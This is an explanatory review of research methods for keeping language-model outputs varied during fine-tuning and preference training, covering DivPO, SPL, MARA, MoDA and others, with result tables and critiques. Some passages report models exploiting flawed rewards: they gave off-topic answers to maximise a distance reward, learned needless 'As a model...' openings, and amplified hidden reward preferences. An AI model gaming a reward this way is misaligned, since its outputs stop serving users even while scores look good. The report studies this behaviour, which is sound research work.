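Models of 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A model judge labeled eight features of each story, such as its genre and setting, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels. For the largest size, the average was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the new method, which avoided about 85% of the drop in entropy from ordinary SFT. Without tags at generation time, the new method scored only 7.01. Adding tags only during SFT also lost most of the benefit, so developers can't easily apply the method to an existing base model.

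Average scores on nine knowledge and reasoning tests were almost the same, at 62.3% and 62.4%. A model judge also found the stories more varied at a given level of quality. But the same Qwen model wrote the tags, labeled the stories and rated them, and one printed story has the line "the cities grew strange, and humans became less relatable to one another". Human ratings would be stronger evidence of quality. All the diversity measures concern meaning, not vocabulary or sentence length.

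### Several answers to each prompt

*PRISM* combines broader training data with random noise in the prompt's embeddings. For each prompt, the researchers collected answers from several models and built a varied subset by repeatedly adding the answer that contributed the most new features. For stories, these features were clusters of similar embeddings. They then fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers with the ordinary loss, while adding small random numbers to the embeddings of special tokens in the prompt, such as formatting markers. They also added new noise each time the model generated an answer.

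Different noise values are meant to lead to different answers, but the loss does not require this. Training draws the noise independently of the example answer, so the noise contains no information about which answer comes next, and a model can reach the lowest loss by ignoring it. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that the noise has an effect.

Each model wrote 30 answers to each of 100 story prompts. The table shows embedding diversity, then quality as judged by two language models, both out of 100.

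| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 30.9, 43.7 | 29.6, 41.7 |
| GEM | 42.3, 44.6 | 39.1, 46.1 |
| Varied answers, no noise | 40.1, 41.8 | 38.4, 44.3 |
| Random answers, with noise | 36.8, 42.2 | 35.7, 45.9 |
| Full PRISM | 41.4, 51.0 | 39.6, 48.8 |

Choosing varied answers produced most of the gain in diversity even without noise. Adding noise raised diversity by only about one more point, but it raised quality by 4.5 to 9.2 points. It isn't clear why random numbers should improve stories so much, so the gain in quality needs to be checked with human ratings and an independent test.

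### Broader data or a new loss

*PRISM* allows a rare comparison of a new loss and more varied training data on the same task. GEM, the new loss, scored higher on both diversity and quality than training on varied answers without noise. This was true for both models, and also on a second test that asked for continuations of books. A new loss can therefore match or beat carefully chosen data, at least when the data come from other language models. The researchers didn't report a test of GEM on the varied answers, so the combined effect is unknown.

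A new loss such as GEM is much easier to try than collecting human data, because it works with existing datasets. However, it can preserve only alternatives to which the model already gives a reasonable probability, and it provides no information about how common each should be. Human data can supply both missing alternatives and their frequencies, as the survey experiments show, but most prompts don't have hundreds of human answers.

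The evidence on over-smoothed prose is limited for both. None of these tests measured how much sentence length varied within a text, so a model could improve on all of them and still write sentences of nearly equal length.

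## Tests of changes to preference training and reinforcement learning

Preference training and reinforcement learning come after supervised fine-tuning, so they can remove the variety that stage preserved. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the preference pairs, the KL penalty, the reward or the prompt used in training. Most of these methods made the answers of small open models more varied, often with little change in automatic quality scores. Few of the tests included human readers, and none measured how much sentence length varied.

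### Choosing unusual answers as winners

DPO trains on pairs made of a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r:

loss = −ln σ( β ln( p(c)/p_ref(c) ) − β ln( p(r)/p_ref(r) ) )

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model makes c more likely and r less likely, relative to the reference model. Developers often sample several answers to a prompt and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. If one kind of story usually scores highest, training on most pairs makes the model more likely to write that kind.

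Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep this loss but select the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

1. Sample a pool of answers to a prompt and score each one with a reward model.
2. Form a top group and a bottom group. With the setting ρ at 30%, the groups cover the highest and lowest 30% of the range of scores.
3. Choose the most unusual answer in the top group.
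4. Reject the most common answer in the bottom group.

DivPO can count an answer as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words, or if another model picks it as different. Suppose four answers score 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.20. The scores span a range of 0.70, and the top 30% of that range starts at 0.69, so the top group contains the first two answers. If the second is more unusual, DivPO chooses it despite its slightly lower score.

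In one test, Llama 3.1 8B generated a first name, birthplace and occupation for an imaginary person 10,000 times. In the table, "online" training means the model kept generating new answers to train on.

| Model or method | Different values as a share of valid answers | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 24% | 46% |
| DPO | 20% | 99% |
| Online DPO | 9% | 100% |
| Online DivPO | 54% | 100% |

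The paper's headline figure of 45.6% more diversity is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows. A reward model gave the DivPO descriptions the same score as the original model's. But the DivPO model produced about 5,200 different first names, which may be more than a random sample of 10,000 real people would have. The DivPO model also trained on how often each value occurred, which is close to what the test measured.

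A second headline figure, a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" with DivPO compared with DPO, refers to lists of five keywords for a story title. DivPO's average reward was 6.4% lower. To test full stories, Lanchantin and colleagues gave the keyword lists to the original Llama and had it write a paragraph from each. The stories based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's. These measures cover vocabulary, so they don't show whether the plots differed more.

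### Giving unusual winners more weight

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary preference pairs but multiplies each pair's DPO loss by δ, the winning story's average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. Suppose two winning stories about a dog's adventures on the moon are 0.1 apart, and a third, about the dog's loneliness, is 0.8 from each. The adventure stories get weights of 0.45 each and the loneliness story gets 0.80, so the ratio of adventure to loneliness is 0.90 to 0.80, where without the weighting it would be two to one.

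They applied the same weight to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which needs no reference model. ORPO adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer to a term that compares the two answers' odds, p/(1 − p).

The training data came from a Reddit forum where several people answer each writing prompt, and readers' votes served as the measure of quality. Chung and colleagues report that their best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, matched the diversity of a human-written dataset and came close to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in quality. They measured diversity in both meaning and style, and a human evaluation supported the result. Training on human stories may explain some of the variety, but weighting also increased diversity compared with ordinary DPO. When there were too few stories per prompt, quality fell until the researchers adjusted the loss or used better stories.

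### Independent tests of DivPO

Two other teams tested DivPO as a baseline for their own methods and got different results. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, used DivPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on five-sentence stories. The chosen stories averaged 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, because many diversity measures favor short texts. The trained models' stories were not significantly more diverse than the original models'.

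The story score measures how far apart the words of a single story are in meaning, while DivPO is meant to make different answers to the same prompt less alike, so this isn't a direct refutation. Deshpande and colleagues did compare different answers to the same prompt in the invented people task. The DivPO version of Llama gave slightly fewer different names, cities and occupations than the original, but they had trained it on stories and not on that task.

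*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which introduces a method called MoDA, found a clear gain from DivPO. Training Qwen3-8B with DivPO raised the embedding distance between the model's answers to open-ended prompts from 0.13 to 0.27, and its average accuracy on seven standard tests from 62.9% to 66.2%. DivPO can therefore work outside the original team's experiments, but the result depends on the training data and the kind of variety measured.

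In Deshpande and colleagues' own method, a model redrafts its story with less repetition. The original and the redraft become a training pair only if the redraft scores higher for both quality and diversity and differs in length by no more than five words. Training on 3,000 such pairs significantly raised the story score for both models. Four people, two of them involved in the study, compared stories from the new method and DivPO, and picked the new method's story as more diverse in 52% to 73% of comparisons. They saw one story from each method at a time, so the ratings don't show whether either model repeated itself across answers.

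### How the KL penalty amplifies a majority

People often disagree about which answer is better. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show how standard training turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. Reward models usually assume that the share of raters q who prefer answer a to answer b equals σ( R(a) − R(b) ). A perfectly fitted reward model therefore satisfies:

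exp( R(a) − R(b) ) = q / (1 − q)

Substituting this into the formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty gives:

p*(a) / p*(b) = p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) × ( q / (1 − q) )^(1/β)

If a reference model gives two answers equal probability and 80% of raters prefer the first, the raters' odds are 4 to 1. Training with β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, so the trained model favors the first answer by about a million to one. A split of 55% to 45% becomes 88% to 12%. Training can also reduce harmless variation in this way. If raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the trained model may use it nearly every time.

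The KL penalty has two parts:

KL = cross-entropy − entropy

Cross-entropy, −Σ p(y) ln p_ref(y), is high when the model gives answers that the reference model considers unlikely. Entropy is the Shannon index H, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. Standard training multiplies both by β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy its own coefficient α:

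J = average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp( R(y)/α )

With α = β, this is the standard objective. With α = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a preference split of 80% to 20% produces answers in the same proportions. The best distribution is also the standard one at a temperature of α/β, applied to whole answers instead of one token at a time. SPL builds this change into training with a modified DPO loss:

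loss = −ln σ( α ln( p(c)/p(r) ) − β ln( p_ref(c)/p_ref(r) ) )

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on chat preferences and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three measures of quality, one of which used a model judge. In all nine plots, SPL gave a better trade-off than raising the sampling temperature of the DPO model. In six, it also did better than DPO with top-k, top-p or min-p sampling. Very high values of α reduced quality, but the answers didn't become mostly nonsensical.

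The best results came from values of α between β and 1, not from exact proportional representation. One likely reason is that disagreement is partly noise. Raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs in the chat dataset, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of this to random error. Giving extra weight to the majority helps remove these errors. Developers can't use SPL to separate mistakes from minority tastes, so they have to decide how much disagreement to preserve.

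Another option is to replace the usual reverse KL penalty with a different divergence. Lanchantin and colleagues cite a 2023 study of DPO in which reverse KL gave the highest accuracy and the least diversity, while forward KL gave the lowest accuracy and the most diversity. Changing the divergence therefore trades accuracy for diversity and doesn't by itself improve the quality-diversity frontier.

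### Evening out the rewards of good answers

Under a KL penalty, equally good answers keep the imbalance they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues, who proved this, propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA):

1. Set a reward threshold for a good answer.
2. Among the sampled answers above it, find the one that the reference model considers most likely. This is the anchor, z.
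3. Give every answer y above the threshold the reward R(z) + β ln( p_ref(z)/p_ref(y) ), and leave the other rewards unchanged.

The added term cancels the reference probability in the formula for the best distribution, so every good answer is equally likely. In the earlier example with two correct solutions, standard training at β = 0.1 left one solution 15 times as common as the other. MARA raises the rarer solution's reward from 1 to 1.27, which gives each solution almost exactly 50% of the probability.

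GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved quality and diversity in both language models and models that design molecules, with either direction of the KL penalty. MARA needs no separate measure of diversity. For long texts, the correction can be much larger than the original reward. If a story's log-probability is 50 lower than the anchor's, the correction at β = 0.1 adds 5 to a reward that might range from 0 to 1. A strange story that barely passes the threshold could therefore get the highest reward, so the threshold has to be reliable.

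Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides an answer's reward by its share of the sampled group. Suppose six of eight samples give answer A, two give B, and both answers have an original reward of 1. Each A then receives 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B receives 1/0.25, or 4. The rewards for each answer total 8, so A no longer gains from being more common.

In their simplified model, training then converges to a point where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. This works well when wrong answers get exactly zero reward. But if one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and 100 mediocre ones have 0.05 each, the mediocre answers would together receive 83% of the probability.

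Inverse probability scaling also needs answers that repeat exactly. If all eight samples are stories with different wording, each has a share of 1/8 and every reward rises by the same factor, even if the plots are nearly identical. To use the method on prose, developers would first have to group similar stories, and the result would depend on how well they grouped them.

### Why difference alone is a bad reward

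A more direct approach is to reward answers for differing from one another, but the most different answer is often irrelevant. Suppose a user asks for a pet suited to a small apartment, and a model gives four answers: a cat, a kitten, a hamster and the Treaty of Versailles. The table shows invented scores for quality and for distance from the nearest other answer, and then the total reward under five rules.

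| | Cat or kitten | Hamster | Treaty of Versailles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Distance | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reward: distance alone | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reward: quality + distance | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Reward: quality + 10 × distance | 1.9 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Reward: quality × distance | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Reward: quality + 10 × distance, with no distance reward if quality is below 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0 |

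The treaty gets the highest reward if the reward is distance alone, or if it is a sum of distance and quality that gives distance too much weight. If the two scores are multiplied instead, or if a quality gate gives credit for distance only to answers above a minimum quality, the hamster gets the highest reward.

*Forty Shades of Blue* compared several of these rules in real training. MoDA uses a gate whose threshold is set separately for each prompt, based on the scores of five answers from the original model. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the seven standard tests when given the role instructions that MoDA uses to produce variety. The distances are for open-ended prompts.

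| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 61.8% | 0.13 |
| Quality + distance | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Quality + 10 × distance | 5.7% | 0.98 |
| Distance alone | 10.7% | 0.99 |
| MoDA's gated reward | 71.6% | 0.26 |

The accuracy of the two models with distances near 1 shows that they had mostly stopped answering the questions, though they would look best from the last column alone.

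DARLING, a 2025 method, multiplies an answer's quality score by a learned measure of how much the answer differs from the others. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, two versions raised the distance between answers to open-ended prompts from 0.13 to about 0.19 and 0.20. Accuracy stayed almost the same with the first version (62.7%) but fell to 57.9% with the second. The second version also wrote much more varied research proposals, but their quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33. Multiplying by quality therefore doesn't guarantee good answers, though DARLING's own developers might have tuned it better.

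*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* measures the diversity of a group of answers with the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two answers with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0.10 when c is 0.95 and 0.75 when c is 0.5. An exact duplicate makes it zero. *Forty Shades of Blue* criticizes this method for giving every answer in a group the same diversity reward, so a repeated answer is rewarded as much as an original one.

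### Letting users switch variety on

Most of these methods change how a model answers every request, including those that need consistency. MoDA instead trains the model to vary its answers according to a short instruction, such as "You are role 3". During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and the reward for each answer increases with its distance from the nearest of the other five. Users can run a prompt with several roles to get varied answers, or leave the role out to get one ordinary answer.

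After training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18. Giving the original model numbered roles had almost no effect, so the gain came from training and not from the instruction alone. The next table shows changes in embedding distance and quality on three tests, with and without written reasoning.

| Test | Distance, reasoning off | Quality, reasoning off | Distance, reasoning on | Quality, reasoning on |
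|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.22 to 0.47 | 4.58 to 5.47 | 0.26 to 0.80 | 4.90 to 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses | 0.14 to 0.55 | 4.03 to 3.80 | 0.16 to 0.88 | 3.93 to 3.71 |
| Research proposals | 0.16 to 0.18 | 4.25 to 3.96 | 0.14 to 0.19 | 3.79 to 3.68 |

MoDA improved both variety and quality on NoveltyBench with reasoning off. When reasoning was on, variety rose much more, but quality fell by almost a third. On a separate set of open-ended prompts, the embedding distance between answers reached 0.91. Qiu and colleagues, using an embedding model they chose themselves, found an average distance of 0.895 between answers picked at random across prompts. Answers to the same question should be closer together than that, so some of the variety probably came from off-topic answers.

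The paper also reports that average accuracy on the standard tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with reasoning off. The model took these tests without a role, so these scores are for its ordinary answers, not the varied ones. The 71.6% for answers with roles comes from the comparison of reward rules, where the gated model's distance was 0.26, versus 0.48 in the main experiment.

Some accuracy gains may reflect better formatting more than better reasoning. Another model, GLM-4-9B, went from 22% to 85% on grade-school math, although the reward model scored general quality rather than correctness. GLM-4-9B also learned to add needless openings such as "As a model...", which the reward model didn't penalize. Removing them raised its NoveltyBench quality score from 2.7 to 3.3, still below the original model's 4.1.

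MoDA is limited to ideas the original model can already produce. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* tries to widen the model's range of ideas by continuing next-token training on a varied collection of creative writing before applying reinforcement learning.

### Solving more problems over repeated attempts

In math and code, variety is useful if at least one attempt is correct and something can identify it. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^N. With 128 attempts, raising s from 0.5% to 1% on a hard problem raises this chance from 47% to 72%. Lowering s from 60% to 50% on an easy problem makes practically no difference. A method can therefore lower single-attempt accuracy and still solve more problems with many attempts.

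Slocum and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on two sets of math problems. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but SPL did best on hard ones when the model had many attempts. On hard grade-school problems, SPL solved 10% more than DPO in 128 attempts and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result at 128.

Li, Zhou and colleagues argue for using other divergences, and tested forward KL and the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence on math problems and database queries. Because these penalties use answers from the starting model, training keeps returning to solutions the model could already produce. They report gains in both single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) and coverage across multiple attempts (pass@k).

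Sinha and colleagues tested inverse probability scaling on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid explanations. They scored the model by the share of those explanations it found.

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 10% | 61% |

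These gains are large, and the score counts only valid explanations, so invalid ones can't raise it. But the method is sensitive to its settings. The 44% on causal graphs was the best result among 15 combinations of group size and a limit on very large rewards. With groups of four answers, the score was only 18%, barely above ordinary GRPO. In the grid experiment with two equally good endpoints, the program trained with this method kept using both but still settled on a few paths to each.

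Success on these puzzles doesn't show that the same methods would improve stories. A checker can verify whether a puzzle answer is correct, but a story's score comes from a reward model that may give certain styles higher scores.

### What the diversity scores miss

A model can become more varied on the measure used in training while remaining repetitive in ways that readers notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined the emotional arcs and types of opening in stories, and found that variety collapsed in both, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. A model could therefore invent new characters and settings but keep opening its stories the same way and taking them through the same emotions. A preliminary analysis suggests that training exploited and amplified hidden preferences in the reward.

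MoDA has a related problem, because its reward and its main diversity score both use embedding distance. *Forty Shades of Blue* also used a separate classifier that estimates whether two answers differ in content. With reasoning off, the classifier's score on open-ended prompts rose from 0.40 to 0.47, while the embedding distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the rise in the classifier's score at least confirms that variety increased. Human judgments would be more convincing, since the classifier was trained on another model's labels.

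The chat and writing experiments with DivPO, SPL and MoDA used models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Deshpande and colleagues used models of up to 13 billion. None of these experiments involved retraining a large commercial assistant, which would take more training stages and require balancing many more goals.

Deshpande and colleagues provide the best evidence on vocabulary diversity within a text. They compared each story's lexical diversity with that of other stories of the same length, so that short texts would not score higher just for being short. For OLMo 2 7B, their method improved most of the vocabulary measures, including MATTR and MTLD, but slightly lowered the reward model's score, similarly adjusted for length.

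The DivPO prompts asked for five-sentence stories, and the chosen stories were about 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. If both followed the instruction, the chosen stories' sentences were about ten words shorter on average. Training on such pairs to increase diversity could unintentionally make a model's sentences shorter without making their lengths more varied.
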